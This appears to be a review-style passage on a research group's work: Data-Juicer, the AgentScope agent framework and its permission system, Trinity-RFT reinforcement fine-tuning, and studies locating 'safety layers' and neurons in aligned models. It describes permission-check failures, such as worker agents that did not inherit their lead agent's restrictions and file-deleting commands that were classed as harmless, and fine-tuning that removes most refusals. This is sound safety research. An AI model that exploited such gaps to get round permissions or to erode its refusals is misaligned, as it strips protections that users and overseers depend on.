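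These experiments measure how fast the system processes data, not how good the resulting models are, so they do not show whether the 2023 gains carry over to other models. Chen and colleagues list remaining weaknesses, including a bottleneck in the machine that coordinates large jobs, limited GPU support, and gaps in language coverage and privacy controls.

There is some evidence that people outside the team use Data-Juicer. Its developers say that it supported five open competitions with more than 3,000 teams, and that Alibaba Cloud customers can use its operators through the company's machine-learning platform. The competitions show that many outsiders could get the software to work, although contestants may have had little choice of tool. The developers also report working with the teams behind Ray and Apache Arrow, two widely used open-source data projects.

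### AgentScope: messages, tools and faults

Choosing the right operators from so many is difficult. Data-Juicer 2.0 lets users describe what they want in ordinary language, and agents built with AgentScope then select and run the operators.

Dawei Gao, Zitao Li and colleagues (2024), in *AgentScope*, designed the framework around messages. Each message records who sent it and what it contains, along with a time and a unique identifier. An agent can either reply to a message or just take note of it. Suppose a user asks whether it will rain in Beijing:

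1. AgentScope puts the question into a message and passes it to an agent.
2. The agent's language model receives the message with a list of available tools and what each one does.
3. The model asks for the weather tool, with "Beijing" as the location.
4. AgentScope runs the tool and adds the forecast to the agent's memory.
5. The model answers the question, or asks for another tool if it needs more information.

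If a second agent is planning the user's trip, a "message hub" can automatically send it the first agent's answer, so the developer does not have to write code for every exchange between the two.

Even this short task can go wrong in several ways, and the 2024 version deals with each differently.

| Fault | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| A service is unavailable | The weather service does not answer in time | Try again, up to a set limit |
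| The format is wrong | The model leaves out a closing bracket | Add the bracket by rule, without calling the model again |
| The content is wrong | The model asks for the wrong city | Have the model, another agent or a person check the answer |
| Only a person can fix it | The access key for the model has expired | Record the problem in a log |

Wrong content is the hardest of these, because a forecast for the wrong city doesn't trigger an error in the software. A second agent might catch the mistake, but agents built on the same model often make the same errors, as Berti-Equille's tests of truth discovery showed. AgentScope makes it easy for agents to check one another, but developers still have to decide which agent's answer to trust.

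Version 1.0 puts more emphasis on single agents that use many tools. In *AgentScope 1.0*, Dawei Gao, Zitao Li and colleagues (2025) base it on a loop in which the model plans a step, acts, looks at the result and plans again. The agent can run several tools at once. If a user interrupts it, AgentScope keeps any partial results and records the interruption in the agent's memory, so the agent can take it into account when it continues. Because models choose tools less well when they have too many, the agent can switch whole groups of tools on and off. Risky code can run in a sandbox, isolated from the rest of the computer.

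As a demonstration, the researchers had a browser agent look up Alibaba's latest share price, which it found through a Google search. One success is little evidence of how often such an agent would fail. To measure this, version 1.0 included an evaluation module that runs tasks repeatedly and sorts them into those the agent always gets right, those it always gets wrong, and those where the result varies.

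### The 2026 releases and QwenPaw

AgentScope 2.0 came out on 25 May 2026 and is largely a rewrite. According to its change log, it is not compatible with programs written for version 1.0. If a model fails, the framework can now switch to a backup model. An agent can also run on a local computer, in a container or in a cloud sandbox without changes to its logic.

The largest addition for safety is a permission system. Before each tool call, the framework checks the developer's rules, the type of tool and the input, then allows the call, refuses it or asks the user. The system includes checks for sensitive files and destructive commands, according to AgentScope's account of version 2.0.

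AgentScope's release notes (2026) show how such checks can fail. Version 2.0.1 let a lead agent create a team of worker agents, but the workers did not inherit its permissions, including any restrictions the user had set. The developers fixed this 11 days later, in version 2.0.2. Until version 2.0.5, on 23 July, the system also treated some "find" commands that deleted files as harmless reads. A sandbox is therefore still useful, because it can limit the damage when a rule misses something.

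The developers also removed the evaluation module in the rewrite, intending to rebuild it later. They removed document retrieval and speech at the same time. The release notes up to version 2.0.5 list the return of those two features, but not of evaluation. Users who moved to version 2.0 that summer therefore needed another way to measure how reliable their agents were.

QwenPaw is a personal assistant built on AgentScope. Alibaba Cloud's Tongyi team announced it as CoPaw on 14 February 2026, as GMT8 Press reported in *Alibaba Cloud announces the release of CoPaw* (2026). It followed OpenClaw, an assistant that runs on a user's own computer and can act without waiting for a question. CoPaw became QwenPaw on 12 April because of closer integration with Alibaba's Qwen models, including small ones that run locally, according to its project page (2026).

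The QwenPaw assistant can run on a personal computer or in the cloud, and it keeps a long-term memory of its work, according to AgentScope's *QwenPaw vs OpenClaw*. It can edit documents, search the web and send messages through services such as DingTalk and Telegram. Version 2.0, a complete rewrite built on AgentScope 2.0, came out on 10 July, according to QwenPaw's list of releases (2026). QwenPaw shows that AgentScope can support a full product, but since both come from Alibaba, it is weak evidence that outside developers would choose the framework.

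## Fine-tuning and the safety of models

AgentScope organises how an agent works but leaves the language model inside it unchanged. Trinity-RFT, another of the team's open-source systems, trains the model itself. *Trinity-RFT* (Pan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a framework for reinforcement fine-tuning, in which a model attempts tasks, receives a score for each attempt, and changes so that high-scoring attempts become more likely. Ordinary fine-tuning instead gives the model finished examples to imitate. Li, Ding and Zhou are again the last three authors, and Li is one of five corresponding authors, who answer questions about the work.

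### How Trinity-RFT trains a model

The core of the system has three parts.

1. The explorer gives a task to a copy of the model, lets it work, and records what it did and what score, or reward, it earned.
2. The buffer stores these records. It can also hold examples from other sources, such as human experts.
3. The trainer takes batches of records from the buffer and updates the model's parameters. At set intervals, the explorer loads the new parameters.

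In Pan and colleagues' simplest example, the reward is 1 if the model's response is identical to a stored answer and 0 otherwise. This rule would give a reward of 0 to "The answer is 42" if the stored answer were "42". Users can write a less strict rule or have a second language model score the responses.

One of the training algorithms that Trinity-RFT supports, GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), compares several attempts at the same task. In its standard form, it gives attempt i, with reward r_i, an "advantage" of

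A_i = (r_i − mean reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

If one of four attempts succeeds, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The successful attempt gets an advantage of 1.73 and each failure gets −0.58, so the trainer makes the success more likely and the failures less likely. If all four fail, there is no difference to learn from and the computing time is wasted. This is one reason to start with easier tasks, and Trinity-RFT can do so by sorting tasks by difficulty before training.

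Data-Juicer's operators do much of this data work, at two points. Before the explorer starts, they can remove duplicate or toxic tasks. Between the explorer and the trainer, they can discard poor attempts, repair failed ones, or add scores for quality, diversity or safety to the reward. The extra scores help when an agent gets a single reward at the end of a long task, which gives little information about which steps were useful. But they also change what the model learns to do, and an automatic quality score with too much weight could favour polished answers that are wrong.

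The explorer and trainer can run on separate machines, and users choose how often to synchronize them. If the explorer loads new parameters after every training step, all attempts come from the current model, so the training is "on-policy". If it loads them after every two steps, the second batch comes from a model that is one step out of date, so the training is "off-policy". FederatedScope makes a similar compromise when it accepts late updates from slow clients.

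Pan and colleagues report that off-policy and asynchronous training, where the two parts run almost independently, was more efficient in their experiments. This fits the design, since neither part has to wait for the other. Li and others in the group returned to the theory in a 2026 paper, *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm*, on the family of methods that includes GRPO.

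Rewards can also arrive late. Pan and colleagues imagine an AI scientist that must wait for an experiment's result. The explorer would save that attempt as "not ready for training", move on to other tasks, and change the label when the result came in. If an outside service fails, the explorer can try again or skip the task, so one broken tool doesn't stop the run.

A reward covers only what somebody chose to score, so a model could become better at its task and worse at refusing harmful requests without the second change affecting the score its developers watch.

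### Finding the safety layers

Developers usually train chat models to refuse harmful requests, a form of alignment. Later fine-tuning can make them less likely to refuse, and repeating the safety training each time is expensive. *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* (2025), by Shen Li, Liuyi Yao, Lan Zhang and Yaliang Li, tries to find the part of a model that recognises harmful requests, so that developers can protect it while they train the rest.

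A language model processes text through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a vector, a long list of numbers, for every position in the text. The vector at the last position is the most useful here because it can contain information from all the text before it. The researchers put every question into the same template, so the text at the last position was always the same. Any difference between two vectors there therefore came from the questions.

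They compared the vectors by cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The result is 1 if two vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. At each layer, the researchers compared pairs of ordinary questions, pairs of harmful ones, and mixed pairs. The ordinary pairs serve as a baseline, since any two questions differ somewhat. Suppose two ordinary questions are typically 30 degrees apart at some layer, while an ordinary and a harmful question are 45 degrees apart. The extra 15 degrees would suggest that the layer is separating harmful questions from ordinary ones.

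A clear gap of this kind appeared in the middle layers. It did not appear in versions of the models from before safety training, which suggests that the training produced it. The researchers could check this in only three of their four models, because Microsoft had not released an earlier version of the fourth, Phi-3.

The gap shows roughly where the safety layers are. To find their exact limits, Shen Li and colleagues used a side effect of safety training called over-rejection. An aligned model may refuse "How to kill the process?", a harmless question about computers, because of the word "kill". The researchers amplified the parameters of a candidate band of layers, counted how many harmless questions the model refused, and then extended the band one layer at a time. Refusals tend to rise if the added layer matters for safety and fall if it doesn't, because amplifying an unrelated layer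 dilutes the effect of the safety layers.

Gahyun Baek, in seminar slides on *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models*, gives the resulting bands.

| Model | Layers in the model | Safety layers | Share of all layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 32 | 6 to 12 | 22% |
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 32 | 6 to 14 | 28% |
| gemma-2b-it | 18 | 6 to 11 | 33% |
| Phi-3-mini-4k-instruct | 32 | 11 to 15 | 16% |

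The term "middle" is loose, since the bands in both Llama models lie entirely in the first half of the layers. Shen Li and colleagues suggest that the layers before the band do initial processing of the sentence, the band detects harmful intent, and the later layers analyse the meaning in more depth. The measurements are better evidence of a change at the band than of these exact roles for the layers before and after it.

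### Keeping the layers fixed

The safeguard is called Safely Partial-Parameter Fine-Tuning, or SPPFT. In ordinary fine-tuning, each step changes the parameters θ of every layer l:

θ_l ← θ_l − η g_l

Here g_l is the gradient, the direction in which the error rises fastest, and η is the step size. SPPFT sets g_l to zero for the safety layers, so they keep their original parameters while the other layers adapt to the new task. SPPFT also takes less computation than training every layer.

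The researchers tried this with four kinds of training data, from ordinary to openly harmful. They measured safety mainly by the harmful rate, the share of harmful requests that a model complies with. According to Baek, SPPFT kept this rate much lower than full fine-tuning did, with similar task performance. Baek also notes that the study covered few models, used a small dataset of 721 items, and did not test the safeguard against strong and varied attempts to get around a model's refusals.

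Keeping the safety layers' parameters fixed does not guarantee fixed behaviour, because fine-tuning can still change the earlier layers that supply their input and the later layers that process their output.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, tested the published bands of safety layers on the same four models and found that fixing them did not preserve refusal when the training data were openly harmful. The models refused more than 92% of harmful requests before this training and at most 19% after it. Fixing the same number of layers elsewhere gave similar results, but this comparison provides little evidence about whether the chosen layers are special, because almost all the refusals had disappeared in both cases.

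These results are hard to reconcile with the original ones. Lee and colleagues say that the earlier study used only ordinary data and data with a hidden trigger, but Baek's list of that study's tests also includes harmful data. Part of the difference may come from what each group measured. Lee and colleagues mainly counted explicit refusals, but a model can avoid doing harm without explicitly refusing, for instance by answering with a legal warning. When they froze larger bands of their own choosing in six models, an automatic safety classifier rated fewer answers unsafe, although explicit refusals had not recovered.

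The method still seems useful against accidents. Lee and colleagues found that fixing layers can help a model keep refusing harmful requests when a few harmful examples get into the training data unintentionally. A company that fine-tunes a model on its own customer records is more likely to face that problem than a deliberate attack by its own staff.

They also question whether safety training creates the ability to recognise harm. They trained a simple classifier on the models' internal vectors and measured how often it gave a harmful question a higher score than an ordinary one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The classifier scored 0.907 to 0.944 on three models without safety training and 0.946 to 0.976 on the aligned versions. Both studies could be right, because cosine similarity compares whole vectors, while a classifier can pick out one small but consistent difference. If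 so, safety training may enlarge a distinction the model already makes. The distinction also survived training that removed nearly all refusals, so a model can recognise a harmful request and still answer it.

### Scattered neurons or whole layers?

Other researchers attribute safety to much smaller units. *Understanding and Enhancing Safety Mechanisms of LLMs via Safety-Specific Neuron* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measured how much individual neurons affected a model's output on a set of harmful queries, and classed those that mattered for every query as "safety neurons". These made up less than 1% of all parameters. Most were in the self-attention parts of the layers, which move information between positions in the text. They were concentrated in the first several layers, and each language had its own set, with little overlap.

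This conflicts with the safety-layers study less than it appears to, because every layer contains a self-attention part, so a band of layers can hold scattered safety neurons. Also, Zhao and colleagues looked for parts that affect the answer, while Shen Li and colleagues looked for the point where harmful and ordinary questions separate. Neurons in early layers could contribute to a separation that becomes visible only a few layers later.

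Some disagreement about location remains. "The first several layers" may or may not reach layer 6, where three of the four bands begin, and probably doesn't reach layer 11, where the band in Phi-3 begins. Running both methods on the same model with the same questions would settle this.

The two approaches protect different amounts of the model. Freezing a band of layers stops between a sixth and a third of the layers from learning, but protects all the neurons in them, whichever language they are used for. Protecting only chosen neurons leaves more of the model free to learn, but the right neurons have to be found for each language. Zhao and colleagues propose RSN-Tune, which preserves safety during fine-tuning by separating the safety neurons from "foundation neurons".

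Newer work on models that handle both images and text gives the neuron view some support. In *Targeted Interpretable Safety Neuron Enhancement for Multilingual Vision-Language Large Models* (2026), training the identified safety neurons improved safety more than training an equal share of random neurons in the same layers, which suggests that the choice of neurons within a layer matters. The models also tended to be safer in languages for which they had more safety neurons.

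Hao Li, Lijun Li and colleagues (2025), in *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering*, use a safety-sensitive layer to clean the training data, and do not need to keep that layer fixed. The procedure in *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering* begins much like the search for safety layers:

1. It scales the parameters of each layer in turn and selects the layer that most changes the number of refusals on an over-rejection dataset.
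2. At that layer, it computes one average vector for a set of safe examples and another for a set of unsafe ones.
3. It compares each new training example with these averages, gives it a score for how likely it is to weaken safety, and filters out the worst.

This is consistent with the safety-layers study's finding that some layers respond to safety more than others, although it selects a single layer instead of a band. It also depends less on the part that Lee and colleagues found weak, because the layer only has to help identify bad examples before training, not keep the model safe during it. Such a filter could catch harmful examples that a list of forbidden words would miss. It protects only developers who want to use it, and a strict setting would also remove useful examples, as with Data-Juicer's filters.

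### Images and private preferences

Li's award-winning paper on image generators, *Responsible Diffusion Models via Constraining Text Embeddings within Safe Regions* (2025), with Zhiwen Li as first author, describes a safeguard for diffusion models. These models start with random noise and gradually turn it into a picture, guided by a text embedding, a set of vectors that represents the prompt's meaning. The safeguard keeps the embedding within regions associated with acceptable pictures.

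Working on meaning has an advantage over a list of banned words, because prompts with different wording can have similar embeddings. But it is hard to decide where a safe region should end. A region that is too large lets unsafe requests through, while one that is too small may distort harmless requests, such as one for a medical illustration.

*Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment* (2026), by Yangfan Jiang, Li, Ding and others, concerns the people whose judgments train a model. Direct preference optimisation, which Trinity-RFT also supports, uses pairs of answers in which someone preferred one to the other. For each pair, it minimises

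−log σ(β [log(p₊/q₊) − log(p₋/q₋)])

Here p₊ and p₋ are the probabilities the model now gives to the preferred and rejected answers, q₊ and q₋ are the probabilities it gave them before training, β is a constant, and σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The sum falls as the preferred answer becomes more likely relative to the rejected one.

Such pairs can contain private questions or reveal a person's opinions, and a model may memorise some of them. The 2026 paper's six authors had already worked together on fine-tuning with differential privacy, a formal limit on how much any one record can change the result. A common method caps each example's influence on training and adds random noise, but the noise also makes it harder to learn from such pairs which answer people prefer.

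Li does not appear to have given any interviews or made any public statements about AI risk or governance.
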